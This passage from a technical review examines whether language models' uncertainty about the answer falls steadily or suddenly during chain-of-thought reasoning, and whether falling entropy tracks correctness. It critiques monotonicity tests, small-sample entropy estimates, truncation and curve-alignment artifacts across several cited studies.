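| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

Final entropy beat the monotone test in all eight combinations. The comparison somewhat favors final entropy, because a yes-or-no test can't rank the chains within each group. The violation count is less limited in this way, and final entropy still beat it in seven of the eight. In the pilot, however, Zhao found that keeping the monotone chains raised accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 2.2 for keeping the chains with the lowest final entropy.

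Cochran did not register this comparison in advance, and the result depends partly on the statistic. Zhao used the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate as one accepts more answers, starting with the most trusted. By that measure, final entropy beat the monotone test in six or seven combinations, depending on the range of the curve. With either range, it did not beat the test for Qwen on GSM8K, the setting closest to Zhao's pilot.

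Cochran also combined the two signals by training a simple classifier on the violation count and the level of agreement among the last five answers. At the same number of accepted chains, the classifier lowered the share of wrong answers by 1.4 percentage points for Qwen on GSM8K and 15.5 points on MATH-500.

### What five samples can measure

Zhao and Cochran both estimate entropy from five answers, which can split in only seven ways. The table gives each split's entropy before and after the Miller–Madow correction, a standard adjustment for small samples that here adds 0.1 nats for each distinct answer beyond the first.

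| Split of the five answers | Entropy (nats) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 3, 2 | 0.673 | 0.773 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.950 | 1.150 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.055 | 1.255 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.332 | 1.632 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.609 | 2.009 |

Zhao got exactly the same share of monotone chains and the same accuracy gap at every tolerance tried from 0 to 0.10 nats. The smallest difference between two entropy values in the table is 0.105 nats, so a tolerance of 0.10 can't cover any rise. A tolerance of 0.20 can cover the two smallest possible rises, and it increased the monotone share from 73.7% to 74.0%, a difference of one chain. Zhao took the identical results as a sign of robustness and suggested that rises in entropy tend to be larger than 0.20, but the spacing of the possible values is a simpler explanation.

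Cochran found 13 different entropy values, because some completions contain no readable answer. Five readable answers give seven possible values, samples of four add four more, and samples of three add another two. Two of these values are only 0.015 nats apart, but small rises were still rare, with 181 of 9,487 rises at 0.10 nats or less. Cochran concludes that researchers learn very little from varying the tolerance when there are only five samples.

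Zhao's check with the Miller–Madow correction has the same problem. The correction leaves the seven values in the same order, so if all five answers are readable, it can't turn a rise into a fall or the reverse. Both this check and the one on tolerance were therefore weak tests of the result.

Small samples also make entropy look too low, because they miss rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues showed this on question-answering tasks in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), comparing estimates from as few as five samples with a reference based on 100. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the true entropy is 0.325 nats, but the average estimate from five samples is 0.219. All five samples agree 59% of the time, which makes the estimate zero.

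Varying the number of samples is a better check. Zhao found gaps of 22.5, 21.9 and 21.2 points with three, five and ten samples per prefix, so the association does not depend on using five. But the share of monotone chains fell from 84.3% to 73.7% and then 69.8%, although the ten-sample run covered only 212 problems. Whether a chain counts as monotone thus depends partly on the number of samples. Changing the sampling temperature was also a real test, and the gap stayed between 14.4 and 23.1 points.

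### Chains that were certain all along

A chain whose five sampled answers agree at every prefix has zero entropy throughout. It counts as monotone because its entropy never rises, although it never falls either. Easy questions produce many chains like this, and models usually get easy questions right.

Sampling noise makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01 at each of six prefixes, so its true uncertainty never changes. With five samples per prefix, the chain has a 78% chance of passing as monotone. If the first answer's probability is 0.9 at every prefix, the chance is only 11%. The test is much more likely to pass the more certain chain, although uncertainty is constant in both.

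The result also depends on the number of prefixes. With three prefixes instead of six, the chances are 91% and 48%. Shorter chains were also more often monotone in Zhao's data: 81.2% of chains with at most three steps were monotone, compared with 64.7% of those with at least six. Harder problems tend to need longer chains, so length alone could produce an association between monotonicity and correctness.

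Length does not seem to be the whole explanation. Zhao still found a correlation of 0.179 between monotonicity and correctness after adjusting for length. Cochran found positive and significant correlations, between 0.110 and 0.272, in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, Mistral and the distilled model on MATH-500, the correlation was close to zero.

Zhao also tried to adjust for difficulty by grouping questions by the agreement among three complete chains. Monotone chains were still more often correct, by 18.2 to 23.5 points at each level of agreement. But three chains are too few to separate easy questions from very easy ones. If a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.9, three chains agree 73% of the time, and at 0.99 they agree 97% of the time. Most questions of both kinds therefore fall in the full-agreement group, even though their chances of producing a monotone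 chain are very different.

Other evidence suggests that the level of uncertainty matters. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured answer distributions for sixteen models on four benchmarks. For the most accurate combinations of model and benchmark, the average number of plausible answers over the whole chain was 0.83 standard deviations below the benchmark's mean. A better test of steady progress would compare only chains that start with the same, fairly high entropy.

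The monotone test can also miss a change in the most common answer. If four of the five answers are 12 and one is 18 before a step, and one is 12 and four are 18 after it, entropy stays at 0.500 nats and the step passes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared chains that different models wrote for the same question and found that chains with closely matching entropy curves could still favour different answers.

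### Chains that are cut off

Zhao limited chains to 512 tokens and Cochran to 600. These limits matter little for Qwen on GSM8K but a great deal on harder problems. Cochran found that 45.0% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains were cut off at 512 tokens, 36.0% at 600, 3.2% at 1,280 and 0.4% at 4,096.

Chains cut off by the token limit could create a false link between total drop and correctness. They end before the model finishes reasoning, so their final entropy is high and their total drop is small. They are also more likely to come from hard problems that the model gets wrong. To test this, Cochran reran Qwen on MATH-500 with a limit of 1,280 tokens. The correlation did not shrink, and its 95% interval went from 0.342–0.489 to 0.423–0.568. The accuracy gap between monotone and other chains fell from 27.5 to 25.4 points. Truncation therefore doesn't explain either result for Qwen.

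The token limit distorts the results for the distilled model, which often writes much longer chains. In a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, more than half of its chains broke off at 600 tokens, and 22% were still unfinished at 4,096. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 34.0%, which Cochran attributes to the token limit rather than the model's ability.

Final entropy is also measured at different points in finished and unfinished chains. Once a chain has stated its answer, the model usually generates nothing more, so completions from the last prefix are empty and the final measurement comes from one prefix earlier, before the answer. When Cochran examined 100 MATH-500 problems in detail, these completions were empty in 65 of 67 finished chains and in none of the 33 unfinished ones, where the final measurement comes at the point of interruption. Cochran has not tested how much this difference affects the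 correlation with total drop.

### How the chain is divided

Cochran instructed the models to put each step on its own line, but the program split the chains at blank lines. Qwen usually left blank lines between steps. Mistral often did not, so the program treated many of its chains as a single step. Cochran excluded 14.0% of Mistral's GSM8K chains because they had fewer than two usable prefixes.

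The program also merged steps in the chains that remained. In the 100 problems Cochran examined for each model, splitting at every line would have given Mistral's GSM8K chains a median of eight steps instead of two, and Qwen's MATH-500 chains 25 instead of seven. Merging steps can hide a rise in entropy, which probably helps explain why Mistral had the highest share of monotone chains on GSM8K, at 69.3%, although it was much less accurate than Qwen or Llama.

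Cochran also allowed at most eight steps per chain, to limit the cost. Around half of Qwen's MATH-500 chains reached that limit, and in those chains everything after the seventh step counted as one step. Zhao set no limit, and reports that dropping chains with fewer than three steps left the pilot's gap at 21.9 points. That rules out a problem with very short chains, but does not show what would happen if the same chains were divided differently. Cochran planned such a comparison but has not run it.

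### Scoring answers from the same samples

Cochran counted a chain as correct if the most common of the five answers at the last prefix was correct. But those five answers also determine the final entropy, so chance affects both measurements at once.

Low final entropy can appear to predict correctness simply because the same samples determine both the entropy estimate and the majority answer. Suppose that for every question in a set, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong answer otherwise. The true uncertainty is the same for every question, so it can't help predict which answers are right. But if we draw five samples per question, the majority answer is correct 88% of the time when all five agree, 77% when they split four to one, and 60% when they split three to two.

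Cochran measured the effect of shared samples on 100 of Qwen's MATH-500 problems by scoring the answer in the original chain instead. The area under the ROC curve for final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the violation count stayed at 0.660 and the monotone test at 0.541. Final entropy's lead over the violation count shrank from 0.112 to 0.038, which is too small to show which predicts correctness better on 100 problems. The correlation between total drop and correctness fell only from 0.350 to 0.315, so shared samples explain little of that correlation.

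Chance also affects which chains are labeled "monotone". Cochran's two runs of Qwen on MATH-500 gave the same label to 83.3% of problems. Because so few chains were monotone in either run, labels assigned at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 75%. Some disagreement is expected because the model wrote new chains for the second run, but the label evidently reflects the particular attempt more than the question.

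### Early or late signals

If monotonicity reflected steady progress, the first few steps might already show which chains will succeed. Zhao found that checking only the first two changes in entropy gave a gap of 16.7 points, 76% of the gap for complete chains. In Cochran's results, the same check gave 50% of the full gap for Qwen on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. The highest figure was 85%, for Mistral on GSM8K, but the typical chain there had only three measured prefixes, so the first two changes were often the only ones.

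*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the model's confidence over short stretches of text generally separates correct chains from incorrect ones better when those stretches come late in the chain. The tests used GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

Reasoning models may behave differently. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) interrupted such models at successive points, asked for an answer and recorded the average probability of the answer's tokens as a measure of confidence. When Qwen3-4B worked on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, correct chains often reached high confidence well before they ended, while confidence in incorrect chains fluctuated. But confidence eventually tended to rise in incorrect chains too,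 so early confidence distinguished correct chains from incorrect ones better than late confidence did.

These findings are compatible with the high score for final entropy in Cochran's distilled model. Hosseini and colleagues report that correct chains averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Although their problems were harder than Cochran's, an entropy reading at 600 tokens is early by comparison, and it may show little more than whether the model had finished.

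## Does uncertainty fall gradually or in sudden drops?

Uncertainty falls gradually in some chains and suddenly in others, and no single shape is typical. In reasoning models, the entropy of the elicited answer often stays high for a while and then drops sharply, but in many chains it also seems to reverse direction before it settles. Published curves can look simpler because they combine many chains. Averaging chains by position smooths out sudden drops, and lining them up at their sharpest drop exaggerates it.

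### Smooth curves

The most direct evidence for a gradual decline comes from *Think or Not?*, which tracks the reasoning model QwQ-32B as it works through problems. After each paragraph of reasoning, the researchers stopped the model, prompted it for an answer and calculated the probability of each option from the model's scores. For mathematics problems, which have no list of options, they searched likely continuations token by token and kept the five most probable answers.

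To compare chains of different lengths, the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1. They then fitted one curve to the chains that ended in a correct answer and another to the rest. In the correct chains, answer entropy fell and the probability of the correct answer rose, but the shape depended on the task:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Fell rapidly at the start |
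| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | Correct and incorrect chains separated smoothly |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | Correct and incorrect chains separated smoothly |
| ProntoQA | Logical deduction | Rose, then fell |

A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, also with 32 billion parameters, gave similar curves.

The researchers suggest that the early steps correct some initial overconfidence. ProntoQA questions also have only two possible answers, so any gradual switch from one to the other passes through an even split, where entropy is highest.

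Some of the difference in uncertainty between correct and incorrect chains existed before any reasoning. Given only the question, QwQ-32B was already more certain on questions it went on to answer correctly, and this effect was strongest on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. On these two benchmarks, little uncertainty remained for long reasoning to remove. When the researchers made the model skip its thinking stage, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 85.0%, against 85.3% with thinking, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 76.3% either way. The model still wrote some explanation before answering, averaging 179 tokens on CommonsenseQA and 612 on MMLU-Pro.

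### Two phases

Xu and colleagues found a much more abrupt drop in uncertainty. They tested three reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic. They divided the reasoning into blocks of tokens, usually 128, and measured the average token entropy of the elicited answer at each step. Before averaging across the chains, they lined them up at the point where each one's entropy fell most sharply.

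The combined curve starts high and uneven, falls steeply, then stays low and stable. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, fewer than 20% of elicited answers were correct before the fall and more than 60% after it. The table shows how far through the reasoning chain the fall came and how its position correlated with final accuracy.

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
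| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.9% | 56.4% | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 31.0% | 54.0% | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 52.0% | −0.26 |

The negative correlations mean that chains that settled earlier were more often correct. Xu and colleagues also conclude that stronger models settle earlier, but the two Qwen models differ by only one or two percentage points. These positions are also percentages of the whole chain's length, so a model that spends longer checking its answer will appear to settle earlier. For example, a drop at token 3,000 comes halfway through a chain of 6,000 tokens but only 30% of the way through a chain of 10,000.

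The positions of the dividing points also don't show that the change is abrupt. Xu and colleagues assume that every chain has one distribution of entropy before some point and another after it, and they also use this assumption to decide when to stop a chain. Fitting two levels to a steady decline would still produce a dividing point somewhere near the middle. Evidence that the change is abrupt has to come from the entropy curves.

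Accuracy seems to change less suddenly than entropy. Xu and colleagues note that accuracy keeps improving for about 20 steps after the change in entropy, so the model becomes confident before its accuracy stops improving.

### Jumps towards the correct answer

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct answer instead of entropy in *Oops, Wait*. They cut reasoning chains short at successive points, prompted the model for an answer and multiplied the probabilities of the correct answer's digits. They expected a gradual rise but often saw a sudden jump.

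The jump is defined as the point where the average probability rises most from the previous four steps to the next four. Every chain that varies has such a point, even one that rises in a straight line. The definition therefore locates the biggest rise but doesn't show that it is sudden, so the size of the rise matters more than the existence of a jump.

The size of the rise varied between models. Hwang and colleagues measured the largest rise within 384 tokens after each "wait" that came before the jump. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which learned from about 1,000. A "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the DeepSeek model as in s1.1-32B. In s1.1-32B, most of the rises were below 40 points, and only 1.6% were close to 100.

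Whether a rise looks sudden also depends on the scale. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose all 1,000 are equally likely at first, and each of three steps makes the correct one ten times as probable while the others share the rest equally:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
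| Correct-answer gain (nats) | | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Answer entropy (nats) | 6.908 | 6.894 | 6.541 | 0 |

The log probability of the correct answer rises by the same amount at each step, but 90% of the rise in probability and 95% of the fall in entropy come at the last step. Progress would therefore look steady in a plot of log probability and sudden in a plot of probability or entropy. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim that reasoning is gradual needs to specify which quantity changes gradually.

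### Peaks at "Wait" and "So"

Another kind of sudden change appears in the model's hidden states. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for links between the correct answer and the hidden state at each token. They ran six reasoning models on 100 problems from the MATH training set and took hidden states from the last layer. They also fed the reference answer into each model and recorded the resulting hidden state.

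Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions, so Qian and colleagues used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It starts with two tables of pairwise similarities, one for the reasoning states ($K_X$) and one for the answer states ($K_Y$). The score is high when pairs that are similar in one table are also similar in the other:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_X J K_Y J)$$

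Here $n$ is the number of pairs of states, $J$ is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. HSIC measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, but its values are not amounts of information in nats.

Most tokens had low, stable scores, with occasional sharp peaks. Qian and colleagues count a score as a peak if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. The share of tokens that were peaks ranged from 0.51% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 4.8% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Under this rule, about 0.35% of scores would count as peaks if they were normally distributed random noise, which is only a little below the lowest figure but far below the highest. The chains in this test averaged no more than 512 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about the later parts of long chains.

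Qian and colleagues converted the hidden state at each peak into its most likely token to find out what the peaks represent. In several models, common tokens included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let". In QwQ-32B, they were mostly ordinary words such as "To", "the" and "we".

These peaks are not sudden drops in uncertainty, because the score describes one hidden state at a time. It usually falls back at the next token, even though the earlier text is still there. Two peaks may also carry the same information. If two tokens each reveal the result of the same fair coin toss, each has 0.693 nats of mutual information with the result, but the second adds no new information. Qian and colleagues prove bounds that connect a model's error rate to the total information in its hidden states. Those bounds include only the information each state adds to the earlier ones, while the measured scores also include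 information the earlier states already carried.

### Removing the words

Qian and colleagues then tested whether the words at the peaks matter. They prevented the model from writing some of these words by setting their probability to zero, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Accuracy fell substantially, while banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. As they banned more of the peak words, accuracy sometimes recovered for a while, partly because a model that couldn't write "Wait" could write "But wait" instead.

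The comparison is fair only if the other tokens are about as common as the banned words. "So" and "Wait" appear constantly in mathematics solutions, but many tokens in a model's vocabulary almost never do, and banning those would have little effect.

Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test and found smaller effects. They sorted common opening words by whether the model gave them a higher probability in correct or incorrect chains. "Therefore" and "So" tended to be more probable in correct chains, and "Wait" and "Alternatively" in incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond when the model was prevented from writing each group of words.

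| Model | No words banned | Words linked to correct answers | Words linked to incorrect answers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

Banning words such as "Wait" lowered the first two models' scores by 3.7 and 4.6 points, even though those words are more common in chains that fail. The third model's score rose slightly, and rose more when the words linked to correct answers were banned.

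Both tests suggest that these words help some models, but they do not show that the words themselves provide information about the answer. "Wait" often introduces a check, and a model that can't write it may skip the check. Any gain would then come from the sentences after "wait". Hwang and colleagues describe their results on the timing of "wait" as correlations, and say that showing causation would require intervening on individual occurrences of the word.

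### Token entropy along the chain

Other studies of whether uncertainty falls gradually or suddenly rely mainly on token entropy, which may not track uncertainty about the answer. Grünefeld and colleagues measured uncertainty at every token in reasoning chains from five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used three measures: the entropy of the prediction, the quantity $p(1-p)$ for the probability $p$ of the chosen token, and an estimate of how much that probability depends on the exact values of the model's weights. They applied each measure to the next token and to the model's eventual answer.

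They reduced each of the six curves to five numbers: its average level early, midway and late in the chain, the slope of the best-fitting straight line, and how closely the curve follows that line. A simple classifier used all 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was correct. Its highest area under the ROC curve was 0.807, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. With only the first 300 tokens of each chain, scores reached 0.801. On ProntoQA, however, the score for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.519, barely better than guessing. Most of the predictive power came from uncertainty about the next token.

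Grünefeld and colleagues summarize correct chains as having "a steeper and less linear decline in uncertainty". Their detailed results support "steeper" for most of the measures, but don't support "less linear" in general. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in correct chains than in incorrect ones on almost every measure, and the pattern reversed in the reasoning models. They also contradict their summary when discussing the results, where they write that a steeper and more linear decline suggests a wrong answer.

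A poor fit to a straight line also doesn't mean that uncertainty fell suddenly. The usual measure of fit, $r^2$, is 1 for a perfect line. A curve that is flat except for a single drop halfway along has an $r^2$ of 0.75. A steady decline has an $r^2$ of only 0.5 if random variation adds as much variance as the decline itself, so it can look less linear than the sudden drop. This matters for token entropy, which varies a great deal from one token to the next.

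According to the uniform information density hypothesis, people spread information evenly through what they say so that listeners can keep up. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) tested whether information is also spread evenly through good reasoning chains, measuring each step's information density by its average token entropy. On AIME 2025 problems, the average entropy curve for correct chains fell smoothly towards zero, while the curve for incorrect chains stayed flat and noisy, with occasional spikes.

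They also scored each chain on local smoothness and global unevenness. A chain is locally smooth if it has few unusually large changes from one step to the next, and globally uneven if the steps vary widely over the whole chain. For each question, they sampled five chains and picked the one with the highest or lowest score on one of these measures. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, chains were correct 40% of the time on average. Picking the locally smoothest chain raised accuracy to 53%, and picking the least smooth lowered it to 27%. Picking the most globally uneven chain gave 52%, and picking the most even gave 33%.

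The local result was more consistent than the global one. Across twelve combinations of three models and four mathematics benchmarks, the smoothest chain did better than the roughest in ten and tied in two. The most uneven chain did better than the most even in only seven of the twelve.

The scores have weaknesses too. The local score counts large changes without adjusting for the number of steps, so it may favour short chains, which are more often correct. The global score rescales each chain's entropies to run from 0 to 1 before taking their variance, so a large spike can make a chain look more even. For example, six steps with entropies of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 have a variance of 0.25 after rescaling. If the first entropy rises to 11, the rescaled values become 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the variance falls to 0.13.

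A chain that is locally smooth and globally uneven could be one whose uncertainty declines gradually from high to low. But Gwak and colleagues measured token entropy, and a model can settle on its answer abruptly while its wording becomes more predictable gradually. Their result would be good evidence against sudden drops only if token entropy closely tracked answer entropy.

### How combining chains changes the shape

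Averaging can turn sudden drops into a smooth slope. Suppose four chains each start with an answer entropy of 1.2 nats and drop to zero in one step, but at different points:

| | Prefix 0 | Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 | Prefix 3 | Prefix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain D | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
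| Average | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

If uncertainty drops suddenly in each chain but at different positions, the average can fall in a straight line. The smooth curves in *Think or Not?* could arise in the same way, because they combine many questions by position. Xu and colleagues report drops around 30% of the way through on easy problems and 55% on hard ones, so averaging their chains by position would also show a gradual decline.

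However, if average uncertainty rises between two positions, it must have risen in at least one chain. The early rise on ProntoQA is therefore better evidence about individual chains than the smooth declines are, unless the curve fitting produced it.

Lining chains up at their sharpest fall has the opposite effect. Suppose entropy is randomly 0.8 or 0.4 at each prefix, with no trend. The sharpest fall in a long chain is then always from 0.8 to 0.4. If we line up many chains at that fall, choosing at random when a chain has several equally sharp ones, their average shows a sudden drop. The table compares this case with a steady decline of 0.1 per step, where each reading is randomly 0.2 too high or too low, and with a real drop without noise.

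| | 3 before | 2 before | Just before | Just after | 2 after | 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Steady decline with noise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| One real drop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the second row, a true fall of 0.1 looks like a fall of 0.5. Any set of fluctuating chains would produce a cliff like this, so the cliff alone is not evidence of a sudden change.

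The curve on either side of the drop is more informative. In the first row, the average returns to 0.6 immediately after the drop, whereas the curves that Xu and colleagues report stay low. Fluctuations lasting several steps could partly reproduce this. But random errors in the entropy readings could not explain why elicited answers go from under 20% correct to over 60%, because the chains were not aligned by correctness. Something real usually changes near the sharpest fall, even if the curve exaggerates how steep the fall is. A cleaner test would take two separate readings at every prefix, using one to find the fall and the other to draw the curve.

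### What single chains look like

Xu and colleagues also plot six individual chains. In all six, uncertainty stays high for a stretch, falls sharply and then stays low. Six examples can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

Xu and colleagues did a larger count, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chains on AIME 2025. They labelled each reading as more like the uncertain phase or the confident one, then sorted the chains by how often the label changed.

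| Pattern | Share of chains | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes confident once and stays confident | 36% | 74.6% | 6,518 |
| Becomes confident, then uncertain again at least once | 63% | 55.6% | 11,027 |
| Never becomes confident | 1% | 0% | 32,678 |

Only about a third of the chains have two phases with a single change between them. The rest appear to reverse, but this probably overstates the number of real reversals, because one stray reading is enough to put a chain in that group. If each reading in a settled chain had a 2% chance of looking uncertain, 64% of chains with 50 such readings would seem to reverse. With one reading every 128 tokens, a chain of 6,500 tokens has about 50 readings in all, and longer chains have more chances of a stray one. Small fluctuations could therefore account for many of the apparent reversals and some of the difference in length between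 the groups.

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured how concentrated the change is in each chain, using forecasts of the eventual answer. The movement at step $k$, written $J_k$, is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the answers' probabilities. For a chain with $K$ steps, the participation ratio is:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k J_k\big)^2}{K \sum_k J_k^2}$$

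The ratio equals 1 if every step moves the distribution equally and $1/K$ if all the movement comes in one of the $K$ steps. With four steps, four movements of 0.2 give 1, movements of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.57, and a single movement of 0.8 gives 0.25.

Across sixteen models and four benchmarks, just over half of the variance in this ratio came from differences between chains that the same model wrote for the same benchmark. Differences between models accounted for about a third, and differences between benchmarks for 4%. Knowing the model and the type of problem was therefore not enough to predict well whether a given chain would change gradually or suddenly.

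Where models were most accurate, movement tended to be concentrated in fewer steps, with an average ratio 0.92 standard deviations below the benchmark's mean. This may partly reflect measurement noise, because the researchers estimated each distribution from 16 sampled answers. If two answers each stay at a probability of 0.5, two such estimates will differ by 0.14 on average, so an uncertain model seems to move a little at every step. A model that is already certain produces no such noise, so its few real movements stand out.

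## Does growing certainty mean growing correctness?

A model can settle on a wrong answer as gradually or as suddenly as on the right one. Growing certainty means growing correctness only if something links the two, most likely training.

### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ask when a fall in answer entropy is a sign of progress. They call their condition the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption: among steps that reduce answer entropy, the correct answer $y$ gains probability on average. More exactly, at every step $k$ where entropy sometimes falls,

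$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{p_k(y)}{p_{k-1}(y)} \,\Big|\, H_k < H_{k-1}\Big] \geq \varepsilon_k > 0$$

The average covers many questions and the chains the model writes for them, so a single step can still reduce entropy while making the correct answer less probable. The assumption applies only to steps where entropy falls.

A small counterexample proves that the condition can fail. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each at probability 0.5. Half the time, the next step moves the correct answer to 0.9, and the other half it moves it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats either way, but the average correct-answer gain is negative:

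$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.36 \approx -0.511 \text{ nats}$$

The correct answer's average probability is still 0.5. Its average logarithm falls because of Jensen's inequality.

The model in this example is badly calibrated because it is 90% sure of an answer that is right only half the time. If the favoured answer were right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or +0.368 nats, which equals the entropy reduction. The average gain is positive whenever the favoured answer is right more than 73% of the time, so a model can be somewhat overconfident and still satisfy the assumption.

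With perfect calibration, any step that changes the answer distribution would raise the log-probability of the correct answer on average. Perfect calibration here means that, among all the cases in which a step changes the distribution from $p_{k-1}$ to $p_k$, each answer $a$ is correct in a share $p_k(a)$. The average rise is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p_k$ from $p_{k-1}$, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ.

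Confident errors weigh heavily in this average. A step that cuts the correct answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 lowers its log-probability by 6.2 nats, about as much as nine steps from 0.5 to 1 would add in total.

### What training can pass on

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a model can inherit links between steps and answers from its training text. If the first $k$ steps of solutions in that text carry at least $\varepsilon_k$ nats of mutual information about the answer, given the question, then a model close enough to the data keeps at least $\varepsilon_k/2$ nats.

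The model must match the data extremely closely. The proof limits how much entropy can change when one distribution replaces another, and this limit grows with the number of possible texts. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the divergence between data and model would have to be below about 0.00000002 nats to guarantee that entropy changes by less than 0.1 nats. The theorem shows that the property can pass from data to model, but doesn't guarantee that it does in a real model.

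The "answer" in this theorem is also whatever answer the model gives, so a model trained on fluent solutions with wrong answers could satisfy it too. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore use later training to explain the link with correctness. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions that end in correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for chains that reach correct answers, which makes similar chains more likely.

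This part of the argument is a conjecture. The paper proves the counterexample and the transfer from data to model, but it does not derive the assumption from any training objective, as it notes in its limitations section. The idea that human-written solutions steadily narrow down the answer is also extrapolated from research on how natural language spreads information over a sentence.

### Sixteen models on four benchmarks

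A direct test would require estimates of the average gain at every step, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues consider too expensive. Instead, they calculate a correlation within each chain, between answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer:

$$\rho = \text{corr}_k\big(H_k,\, -\log p_k(y)\big)$$

This alignment coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the correct answer tends to be more probable at the prefixes where entropy is lower. The researchers averaged it over questions for sixteen models on GSM8K, the algebra problems in MATH, the science questions in ARC, and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems that tests whether models handle changes in wording.

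Six of the models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table shows their average coefficients on the two benchmarks that differ most.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.530 | +0.522 | −0.560 | +0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.361 | +0.576 | −0.204 | +0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.682 | +0.744 | −0.098 | +0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.315 | +0.755 | −0.393 | +0.487 |
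| Gemma-2-9B | −0.297 | +0.641 | −0.617 | +0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.783 | +0.867 | +0.288 | +0.726 |

Across the four benchmarks, the tuned version had the higher coefficient in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on SVAMP, where the coefficient fell from 0.424 to 0.399 after tuning. Larger models also tended to have higher coefficients than smaller models in the same family.

Alignment does not always begin with fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 base models were both strongly positive on GSM8K, and the larger one was positive even on MATH. Their pre-training text may have contained many worked solutions with correct answers, in which case the contents of the data would matter more than the training stage.

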